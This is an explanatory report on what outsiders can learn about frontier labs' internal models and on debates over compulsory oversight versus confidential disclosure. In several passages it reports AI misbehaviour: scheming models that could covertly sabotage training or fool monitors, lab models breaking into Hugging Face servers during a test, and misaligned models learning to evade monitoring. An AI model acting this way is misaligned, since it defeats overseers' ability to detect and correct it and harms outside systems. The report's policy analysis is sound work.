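# What outsiders can and cannot see of frontier AI labs: capabilities, locations and use in critical infrastructure

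## What outsiders need to know about a frontier lab

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. These companies sell access to some of their models and keep others for their own use. Outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies choose to publish, and have particular trouble establishing what the strongest models can do, which machines they run on, and which services now depend on them.

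A model's abilities limit how much harm its misuse or malfunction could do. Its location determines who could inspect it, steal it or switch it off. Its use in other systems, such as payments or hospital records, determines what would break if someone switched it off. Knowing one of these things is not enough to work out the others. For example, an official with a map of every large data centre would still not know which model was running in which building, or for whom.

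Knowing what a lab's models can do has become more pressing in 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who describe unreleased models as far more powerful than anything either company has put on sale. These people are anonymous and readers cannot check their claims directly, but mathematical results that both companies have published from unreleased models support their account.

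### What a model is, and what it runs on

A model is a program that a developer trains on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the strengths of the connections between many small processing units until the output improves. Those strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions. Compute is the computing power that training or inference uses, counted in operations or in hours of chip time.

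Even an outsider who knew exactly how much compute went into training a model would not know what it can do when its owner spends heavily on running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a growing share of ability comes from inference, where a developer can let a model reason for longer or have it attempt the same problem many times. Lawmakers have nonetheless treated training compute as a convenient measure of a model, and the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act are based on it.

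*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans and carries them out over many steps, creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Its glossary also distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model together with its interface, content filters and other parts. Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving certain kinds of help) are partly built into the system around the model, so the same model can reach customers as a cautious product and staff as a much less restricted tool.

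### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-4 is long out of date as a product, but its history is unusually easy to follow because OpenAI later gave dates for several of the steps.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula the company used to forecast GPT-4's loss: L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, none trained with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started. It found that the final loss was very close to the forecast. The company thus had a decent estimate of one measure of GPT-4's quality months before the model was finished.

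Outsiders see little of this stage. A training run's use of chips and electricity shows that something is happening, but not what will result. Loss curves would reveal more, but labs rarely share them. OpenAI published its own in November 2026, and in December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders can infer some things from such charts. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, combined the labels on OpenAI's chart with public remarks to guess that five to six months separated two of its recent models, and offered this as a hypothesis for others to beat, not as a finding. Loss also does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which, as Kaplan explains, models learn to write code and solve science problems, so the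 curves do not show its effects.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe test versions. Their fields ranged from cybersecurity to nuclear risk. One version, "GPT-4-early", followed instructions but had few safety measures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Dozens of people outside the company therefore knew about the model before the public, which read about their work seven months later in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

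Meanwhile OpenAI's own staff had the model, for six months according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). That paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. An internally deployed system does real work, unlike one in the test stage, and its settings differ from those of a public product. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and can let a system read the company's code or launch training runs. How far they go in practice is unclear. In 2025 Stix and colleagues found no public evidence either way on the permissions that internal systems have.

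By default, outsiders see nothing of this stage. They learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose something, an employee talks, or something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a post published in August, is a disclosure by the company. It reports that "an unreleased research version of Claude" raised the share of zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, from 41.6% to 67.2%. A result like this shows that a model exists and is strong at mathematics, but outsiders cannot tell from it how good the model is at breaking into computers or where it runs.

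Developers often give a few partners access to a model before its general release. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant, ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI had announced the model. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) recounts that outside researchers suspected Bing Chat was using a new model, which the two companies later confirmed in a joint announcement. Until then, people were using GPT-4 without knowing it. The same can happen with any service built on another company's model, which is one reason dependence on these models is hard to map.

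OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and after that outsiders no longer depended on the company's goodwill for evidence about the model. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as signals that a public product generates. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, as developers do with most of the strongest models. Publishing the weights lets anyone with the hardware examine the model's internals, which helps outsiders assess what it can do. But it also makes the model much harder to locate, because the developer can never recall it or monitor every copy.

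Labs keep using models internally after releasing them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore use a wider definition of internal deployment. It includes every model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. The narrower definition, which covers only unreleased models, would exclude a model from the day of its release even if it was still writing code for its successor.

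### Four kinds of outsider

Outsiders are in very different positions. Members of the public mostly read system cards, research papers and leaks in the press. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who grades AI companies on their documentation, took this as an admission that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

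A customer can also put questions to the model and study the answers. On a service hosted behind a web page, that is nearly all a customer can do. A programming interface allows more systematic work. For example, outside researchers used OpenAI's interface to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Customers also know best what they have connected a model to, but each knows only its own connections, and none can query a model that the lab has kept for its staff.

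Assessors whom a lab invites in can see much more. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first cross-company assessment of the risks from internal use. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The weakness of this arrangement is that the lab chooses its assessors. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers it chose for GPT-4 were skewed towards people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably gave more weight to risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

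Governments can compel AI companies to disclose information, but they may not know what to ask for. California, for example, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators still cannot determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data.

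### How the field closed

Labs used to hold back much less. When OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this process staged release. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied misuse, bias and detection, with early access under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

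The secrecy around GPT-2 was temporary, and outsiders could nearly keep pace with it. Students in Munich and at Brown University rebuilt the model on their own, and the Brown group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that hiding the larger model could no longer stop a motivated imitator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so students can no longer find out what a lab has by rebuilding it.

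Solaiman later charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that they were open up to GPT-2 and tended to become more closed after it, especially at large companies with powerful models. The public knew Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher only through what the companies chose to show. At the most closed end of her scale, outsiders do not know that a system exists.

OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", whereas in 2019 it had cited misuse. Its chart of loss against compute showed compute only relative to GPT-4's. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* estimates from that chart that GPT-4 has about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments),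 assuming that loss on computer code is comparable to loss on ordinary language. The largest training set reported at the time held 1.4 trillion tokens. Either OpenAI had found twenty times as much text as any known rival or an assumption behind the estimate was wrong, and outsiders could not tell which from OpenAI's report.

### Where the positions part

There are three views on what to do about this. One is that outside oversight of unreleased models should be compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei himself heads a company that the law would bind.

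Another view is that labs should be allowed to work in confidence and decide for themselves what to disclose and to whom. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when it kept technical details from the public and promised to share more of them with selected third parties. Publishing details of internal models can reveal research strategy to competitors, expose safeguards to attackers, or push rivals to go faster when they learn how much compute a lab has moved to internal research. Charnock and colleagues list all these risks but think most are manageable if the public gets summaries and the sensitive material goes to regulators and trusted assessors.

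Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes relying on public release where others would rely on inspectors. A lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Labs could take time to add safeguards before release. Patel argues that a model still too dangerous to release with safeguards would be even more dangerous if used to build the next one.

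Much of this disagreement is about values, but a good part is about facts. If internal models are only weeks ahead of public ones, outsiders can already learn most of what they need from ordinary releases. If the lead is long and growing, as Patel expects, the models outsiders can examine are always well behind the ones labs use internally. Inspection is worthwhile only if tests reveal what a model can do, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A rule about unreleased models also works only if someone can find the computers they run on. The case for confidentiality depends on whether labs have told the people affected when something went wrong, and the case for release depends on whether safeguards hold against determined users. If power, water or hospitals already rely on these models, an order to withdraw one could itself cause harm, so officials would want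 to know about that reliance before issuing the order.

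## The case for compulsory outside oversight of unreleased models

Tests and rules for AI models mostly apply when a company releases a model to the public. Supporters of compulsory oversight think this is too late, because a model can do harm as soon as anyone inside the company uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, compares AI models with ordinary products. A badly designed car or toy mainly endangers the people who buy it, so a crash test or a check for choking hazards before sale deals with most of the risk. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or an agent could pursue unintended goals while working on the company's own systems. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it, because a company can take a product off the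 market, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

### From internal use to outside harm

Three months later Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked this into a longer argument. The argument starts from the incentive to keep models in-house. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose model can do their work may gain more from using it than from selling access to competitors. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* predicts that the most advanced systems "will first, and maybe exclusively, exist behind closed doors".

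A model used inside the company may also have fewer restraints and more access than a public one. Stix and colleagues give three reasons to expect this, though they call this part of their argument speculative. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff are under some pressure to loosen them. Faults that no customer sees do less damage to a company's reputation. And a model that helps to train its successor needs chips, code and data that no customer's model would get. Later evidence is mixed. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's published account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, and a 24-hour period in which Anthropic stress-tested its Mythos Preview model before wide internal use. So at least two labs do restrain their internal models, though outsiders can't easily judge whether 24 hours was long enough.

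Internal models now routinely help to build their successors, which was largely a forecast in early 2025. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex, and Anthropic's staff became about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. A flaw in one model could therefore pass into the next. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A scheming model that worked on training could tamper with data or leave hidden weaknesses in later models while appearing to do its job well.

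Stix and colleagues also calculate how much faster research might go. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that E(t) = E₀ × 3^t, where t is in years. After one year, a developer needs a third of the compute to get the same performance. If an AI system raised the yearly factor from three to nine, a year's worth of progress would take six months, because 9^t = 3 gives t = 0.5. This doubles the rate of progress, although Stix and colleagues describe it as tripling. Tripling the rate would require a yearly factor of 27, and a year's worth of progress would then take four months. The calculation is an illustration and not a forecast, but at either rate a yearly review would miss a lot.

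Unreleased models can harm people outside the companies that build them. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, two of the company's models, one of them unreleased, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Such models could also concentrate power. A company that could multiply its research workforce many times over might outcompete firms in almost any industry it entered. In the extreme case that Stix and colleagues describe, one executive and a few trusted researchers use a very capable system to seize political power. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, and an AI system could replace most of them. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the argument about concentration of power depends on how plausible one finds the scenario.

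The last premise is that outsiders would get no warning. Until now, they could watch for rapid progress by tracking chip purchases and data centre construction. But a company that improved its models mainly through better software might not need much new hardware, so even that signal could be missing. If all the premises are right, a rule that takes effect at release will not cover the period when the risk to outsiders may be greatest.

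After the Hugging Face intrusion, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the argument to current American policy. Toner (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the White House had begun to require, in practice if not in law, that companies test their strongest models before wide release. She thinks such tests are sensible, but says that focusing on release dates "completely ignores" what companies do with those models beforehand.

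### What its supporters ask for

These authors agree more on the problem than on how much compulsion it calls for. Stix and colleagues make the most detailed argument for oversight, but they address their recommendations to the companies and do not, strictly, propose making it compulsory. Each company would set up a team to test models for scheming before staff start using them, and a board, preferably external, to decide whether internal use may go ahead. The team would write a system card for the internal model and give it to the staff using the model and to selected government agencies. Stricter measures would apply only if a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold fixed in advance. The public would get no more than an outline, partly to avoid encouraging rivals to race. Stix and colleagues leave open the possibility that government officials might one day sit on the board or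 veto decisions, but they put government intervention outside the scope of their proposal.

METR wants companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier, publish their policies for handling what they find, and protect employees who report violations. It also wants strong security to be compulsory, as it is for people who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology.

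Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), go further and write that the US government "must require additional transparency" about internal models and how companies use and protect them. They doubt that competition will produce enough security by itself. The strongest protections are expensive and slow research. Some work, such as fixing bugs in free software that every lab uses, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. And a company that waits for a theft before investing may act too late, because good security takes time to build. Acharya and Delaney also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models by voluntary agreement, to start testing earlier in development.

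Stix made the case to a general audience in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, an article written with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist (Bengio and Stix, 2025). It calls companies' private development of AI a threat to society. Bengio (2025) summarised the article as an argument that transparency and "effective public oversight" are essential.

Toner's proposal is the easiest to put into practice. Companies already test models before release, and Toner would have them run the same tests regularly, "say, quarterly", on their best internal model, whether or not they plan to release it. This would need no new science, and companies could no longer delay the tests by delaying the release. But a lot can happen between quarterly tests, and someone has to establish which internal model is the best. Testing can also be dangerous, since the Hugging Face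 intrusion happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. A law requiring more frequent tests would also have to set standards for containing the models during them.

### What companies would have to report

Charnock and colleagues turned the general demand for transparency into a list of questions under four headings. The table gives one slightly shortened question from each heading and the main reason for asking it.

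| Head | Example question | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as offensive hacking? | Whether public models are still a fair guide to internal ones |
| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | How far an error or sabotage could spread before anyone noticed |
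| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? | Whether the safeguards hold up against a serious attempt to defeat them |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access to internal models, and how senior are they? | How few people control the strongest models, and how many could misuse them |

Companies could answer other questions with figures from their own records, such as what share of internal computing goes to internal models, or whether agents typically run for minutes, hours or days without human direction. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies start with four questions that provide a lot of information with little burden: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training pipeline humans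 review. The four do not include the question of who has access, although it bears most directly on the concentration of power.

Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. One possible trigger for an early report is a change that undermines the company's safety case, its structured argument that a particular use of a model is safe enough.

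The obvious weakness is that the company writes the report. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't confirm much of it without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a published claim that later proves false can be held against them. This deters companies only if false claims are discovered some other way. They also mention the risk that a company obliged to publish its findings may avoid looking too closely at its own practices.

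### Reactors, drug trials and banks

Supporters of oversight often point out that governments already inspect other dangerous industries from the inside. The strength of this argument depends on what inspectors there can measure.

Resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant can read temperatures, pressures and radiation levels and compare them with limits in the plant's licence. Engineers understand quite well how those readings relate to the chance of an accident. For AI labs, Stix and colleagues suggest logs of what each model did, dashboards showing who used it, and alarms for unauthorised access, all of which resident inspectors could review. But nobody knows what dashboard reading would show that a model had become dangerous. A scheming model would also try to hide what the inspector was looking for, whereas a reactor's temperature is the same whether or not anyone checks it. According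 to Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

Bengio prefers the comparison with drug regulation. In April 2026 he called for a body similar to the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee both the development and the deployment of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). The FDA reviews a company's plans before anyone takes a new drug, and the later trials usually compare treated and untreated patients on an outcome that the researchers chose beforehand. AI labs have nothing as good, only test scores, and it is often unclear what a score implies about harm. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had studied OpenAI's biological risk tests for a 2024 model: "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" The comparison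 also does not fit the argument for overseeing unreleased models well, since clinical trials mainly protect patients, and METR lists trials of medical devices among the methods designed for products that endanger their users.

Banks are a better match. Toner points to "resident examiners", teams of regulators who work inside the offices of major banks. An examiner can recalculate how much capital a bank holds against its losses, and can check individual loan files to see whether the bank graded the loans honestly. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to a loan file would be the record of an agent's work. An examiner could sample changes to the training pipeline and check whether human experts reviewed the share that the company reported. That would test the company's answers on usage and governance, but not on what the model can do. Banks also follow common accounting rules, while Charnock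 and colleagues leave standardising AI reports to future work.

Capabilities and behaviour may also get something like a resident examiner. In October 2026 Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators with persistent, deep access to a company's models, who would check its claims about scheming. These evaluators could be hard to find because, as an August commentary in Fortune (2026) observed, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build it. The commentary expressed hope that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a market for independent checking and draw engineers and auditors into it.

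The closest precedents are less famous. In the United States, nobody may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins without a certificate from the health department, even for research that will never lead to a product. As Stix and colleagues explain, an applicant must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security assessment by the Attorney General. A company that wants to test a new pesticide before registering it for sale needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which considers earlier toxicity results. These rules show that a government can regulate something dangerous before it goes on the market, but not that governments usually do, because Stix and colleagues deliberately focused on cases where such regulation existed.

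The pathogen rules also depend on a list that names agents such as Ebola, so an inspector doesn't have to work out how dangerous each one is. There is no such list for AI models, and a regulator would have to test each new model to decide whether it belonged on one. Some duties could apply without that decision, such as securing the weights, keeping logs and reporting incidents. These are also the duties an inspector could check most easily with existing methods.

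### How far the companies go

Companies have been more willing to support openness about internal models than a law requiring it. In August 2025 Acharya and Delaney wrote that at least one leading company, which they did not name in the text, had called for mandatory disclosures. Anthropic's Amodei has since gone much further and proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the labs. The four labs that let METR assess their internal models in 2026 did so voluntarily and could stop.

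The companies' own safety policies have the same limitation. Stix and colleagues note that by April 2025 OpenAI's policy covered important agents "deployed only internally" and Anthropic's mentioned use by its own employees, but each company can rewrite its policy. Some had also proposed "voluntary partnerships" with the US government, and Stix and colleagues think companies could reveal more about their internal models in return for energy supplies or help with security. Such a deal would appeal to companies that need the government's help, but it would reveal nothing about a company that preferred to do without it.

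## The case for confidential work and voluntary disclosure

Companies can't take back details they have published. People who want frontier developers to keep most of their work confidential worry that publication will help thieves, lead rival labs to rush, give away trade secrets or damage national security. The US administration cites national security and commercial confidentiality when it withholds its own AI records, and OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Few people accept all four arguments, though, and one of the strongest advocates of secrecy wants the government more involved in the labs.

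The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets summaries while regulators and trusted assessors get the details. Charnock and colleagues work out how this could apply to a lab's internal models. The confidential information would go to evaluators such as METR or bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office.

| Information | For the public | For regulators and trusted assessors |
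|---|---|---|
| How an internal model relates to released ones | The same facts, after a short delay | The facts at once |
| Compute spent on internal models | A relative or high-level figure | Chip-hours, under a confidentiality agreement or in a non-public report |
| What the models do | Broad tasks, such as coding | The specific pipelines, and how much the models do unsupervised |
| Safeguards | A general or redacted account | Details that an attacker could exploit |
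| Governance | A summary | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Until the risks are clearer, Charnock and colleagues would let the labs decide what to disclose and what to keep confidential, which is a large concession.

### Theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the theft argument in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted labs to guard their model weights and algorithmic secrets as closely as military secrets. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Algorithmic secrets, his term for the methods that let a lab train a better model with the same chips, may be harder to protect because an employee could pass many of them on in a short conversation.

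Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were worth about half an order of magnitude of compute a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. On that estimate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times as much compute. He thought US chip export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese labs, so stealing one year's worth of methods would roughly cancel that effect. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because neither a thief nor a robbed lab has much reason to disclose a theft.

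Security at the labs is still well short of what he asked for. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places it at about level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the intelligence services of a capable state. Publishing the layout of a site's defences, or the way a lab monitors its models, would make an attacker's job easier. Charnock and colleagues point out that the attacker could also be a misaligned model, which might learn from a published description how to avoid the monitors.

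But much safety information is of little use to a thief. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods of shaping a model's behaviour, such as training it to follow written principles, from the monitors and classifiers (automatic filters) that catch violations. Describing the training methods generally reveals no weakness. Companies can share details of the classifiers with assessors, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they gave British and American government testers non-public versions of theirs. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers.

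The theft argument also doesn't support keeping governments out. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies can't defend themselves against a determined state, and wants the government to vet staff and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body to run regular test attacks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs publish security milestones and report their progress towards them. Anthropic already publishes a roadmap that shows how far its security is from the company's goals for about a year from now.

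Tiered disclosure fails if recipients can't protect the details they are given. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Each new recipient adds to the risk. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with five recipients and 33% with twenty.

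How much this matters depends on what the recipient holds. The contractor had access to a working model, but stealing an assessor's written report would not give anyone a model to run. Assessors could also avoid creating a second copy of sensitive material by reading it on the lab's own machines, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Labs also leak information themselves. A month before the contractor incident, Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured publishing system.

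### Racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer and therefore more dangerous. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. A leader with a narrow margin then can't pause to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is complete. In a close race, a team that took those six months might lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader would also struggle to accept a safeguard that made its system slower.

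This argument is mainly about publishing code and methods, which rivals can copy. News of a leap gives rivals nothing to copy, but it may make them work faster. Suppose a rival is L months behind a leader that has paused, and the news makes the rival work k times as fast. It catches up after L/k months. If the rival speeds up by half, it closes an eight-month lead in about 5.3 months, too soon for the leader to finish Bostrom's six months of safety work. In this example, secrecy about the leap changes the outcome only when the lead is between six and nine months, because a shorter lead is too short even if the rival hears nothing, and a longer one leaves enough time even if it hears the news. A rival short of chips might not be able to speed up much.

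Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities had "a mixed effect", because it also helps governments and the public to prepare. He was much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He argued that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Outsiders, he thought, may correct this bias.

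Charnock and colleagues, who in 2026 again raised the worry that disclosure could make labs race, would share figures on internal compute only with regulators and consider the remaining risk small. But publishing only a summary protects less against racing than against theft, because one sentence may be enough to make rivals hurry. Charnock and colleagues also want labs to report any sudden jump in abilities such as hacking, and rivals would learn of the jump from even a short, honest report. A lab could delay the public report, but the public would then have less time to prepare.

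Concerns about racing are a less convincing reason for labs to hide leaps in capability when the labs publicize some of those leaps themselves. Anthropic, for example, announced a significant leap in Mythos Preview's hacking ability, with detailed test results, before releasing the model.

### Trade secrets and the cost of reporting

Economists have long argued that a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and so has less reason to look for new ones. Bostrom applied this argument to AI but did not find it conclusive, because copying takes time, which gives an inventor a head start even without secrecy, and because talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He could not say whether requiring openness would speed up AI research or slow it down. Anyone who thinks the research is already going too fast would not see a slowdown as a drawback.

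The secrets that reports on internal models could reveal are often specific, such as the point in training at which a lab uses a model, or the existence of a new training run months before release. Delays and summaries can protect most of these secrets, but they don't help a company when a regulator reads the full report and dislikes its findings. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and think the company is still better off learning of a problem before it causes an incident. A company may well disagree, but avoiding embarrassment is a weak reason for the public to accept secrecy.

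The amount of work that reporting would take is harder to judge, because Charnock and colleagues don't estimate it. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a lab has to draw up an inventory of its internal models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs need this inventory for their own security, since they keep versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave, some of which may never be fully evaluated. If so, a careful lab would have to do most of the work even if it reported nothing. Regular testing adds work each time, and the relevant tests of research and programming skill are difficult to run reliably, but labs already publish results from them when they release a model.

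### National security

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. His agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and he said questions about the secrecy were "for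 NSA".

This is the strongest case for confidentiality in the debate, because a published method might let others attack systems before their owners could replace them. It is also a fair example of tiered disclosure, since companies told the agencies, the agencies told operators what to do, and the public got a short warning.

However, even the warning showed foreign intelligence services that there is a valid attack to look for. Nuclear physicists faced the same problem in 1940, and Aschenbrenner compares AI secrets in general to theirs. Enrico Fermi's measurements that autumn suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and a German laboratory could have avoided a search by learning that fact alone, so even a summary of such a result is unsafe. Yet a bank or hospital could learn from the December warning only that it should hurry, not which algorithm the discovery affected.

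The administration has also withheld the rules under which it gets early access to new models. In August 2026, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would see the details, and Forlini (2026) reported the same for Fortune. The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text that month and then sued. It argued in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records is measured "in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review and Congress faced a decision on related legal protections as early as 30 September.

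The government refused to disclose any of the 30 records it found on its pre-release AI review framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages to AI labs identifying "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

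A seven-page procedure is less obviously dangerous than a method for breaking encryption. Some of it may be sensitive, perhaps the details of tests, but the government maintained that it could not safely separate out and publish any part. As a result, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tiered disclosure depends on the people in the inner tier publishing something, and here they published nothing. Publishing the list of partners would also have shown outsiders which organisations were first to use the newest models.

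### Voluntary commitments and private sharing

Instead of compulsory disclosure, supporters of confidentiality propose that companies make voluntary commitments, open their work to assessors they trust, and publish summaries. The administration's main example is the White House accord of September 2026, a one-page pact in which six companies accepted internal controls and outside auditing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei also signed, but told reporters the accord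 was only "a start".

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that people tend to be more candid with an assessor who will not embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidential reviews can be more open and collaborative. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company shared existing internal documents, which a government inspector might not have known to ask for, and answered questions in writing and in conversation.

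Bostrom saw that the choice of audience is partly political. Some people expect experts and officials to handle a difficult technology better without a noisy public debate, while others think the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders. Confidential assessment suits the first group, but it can satisfy the second only if the assessor is free to tell the public when a company ignores a serious finding.

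That possibility is realistic. The public learned of internal safety warnings at OpenAI from a New York Times report, which Basu notes appeared on the day the companies signed the accord. According to the report, OpenAI executives had brushed the warnings aside months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

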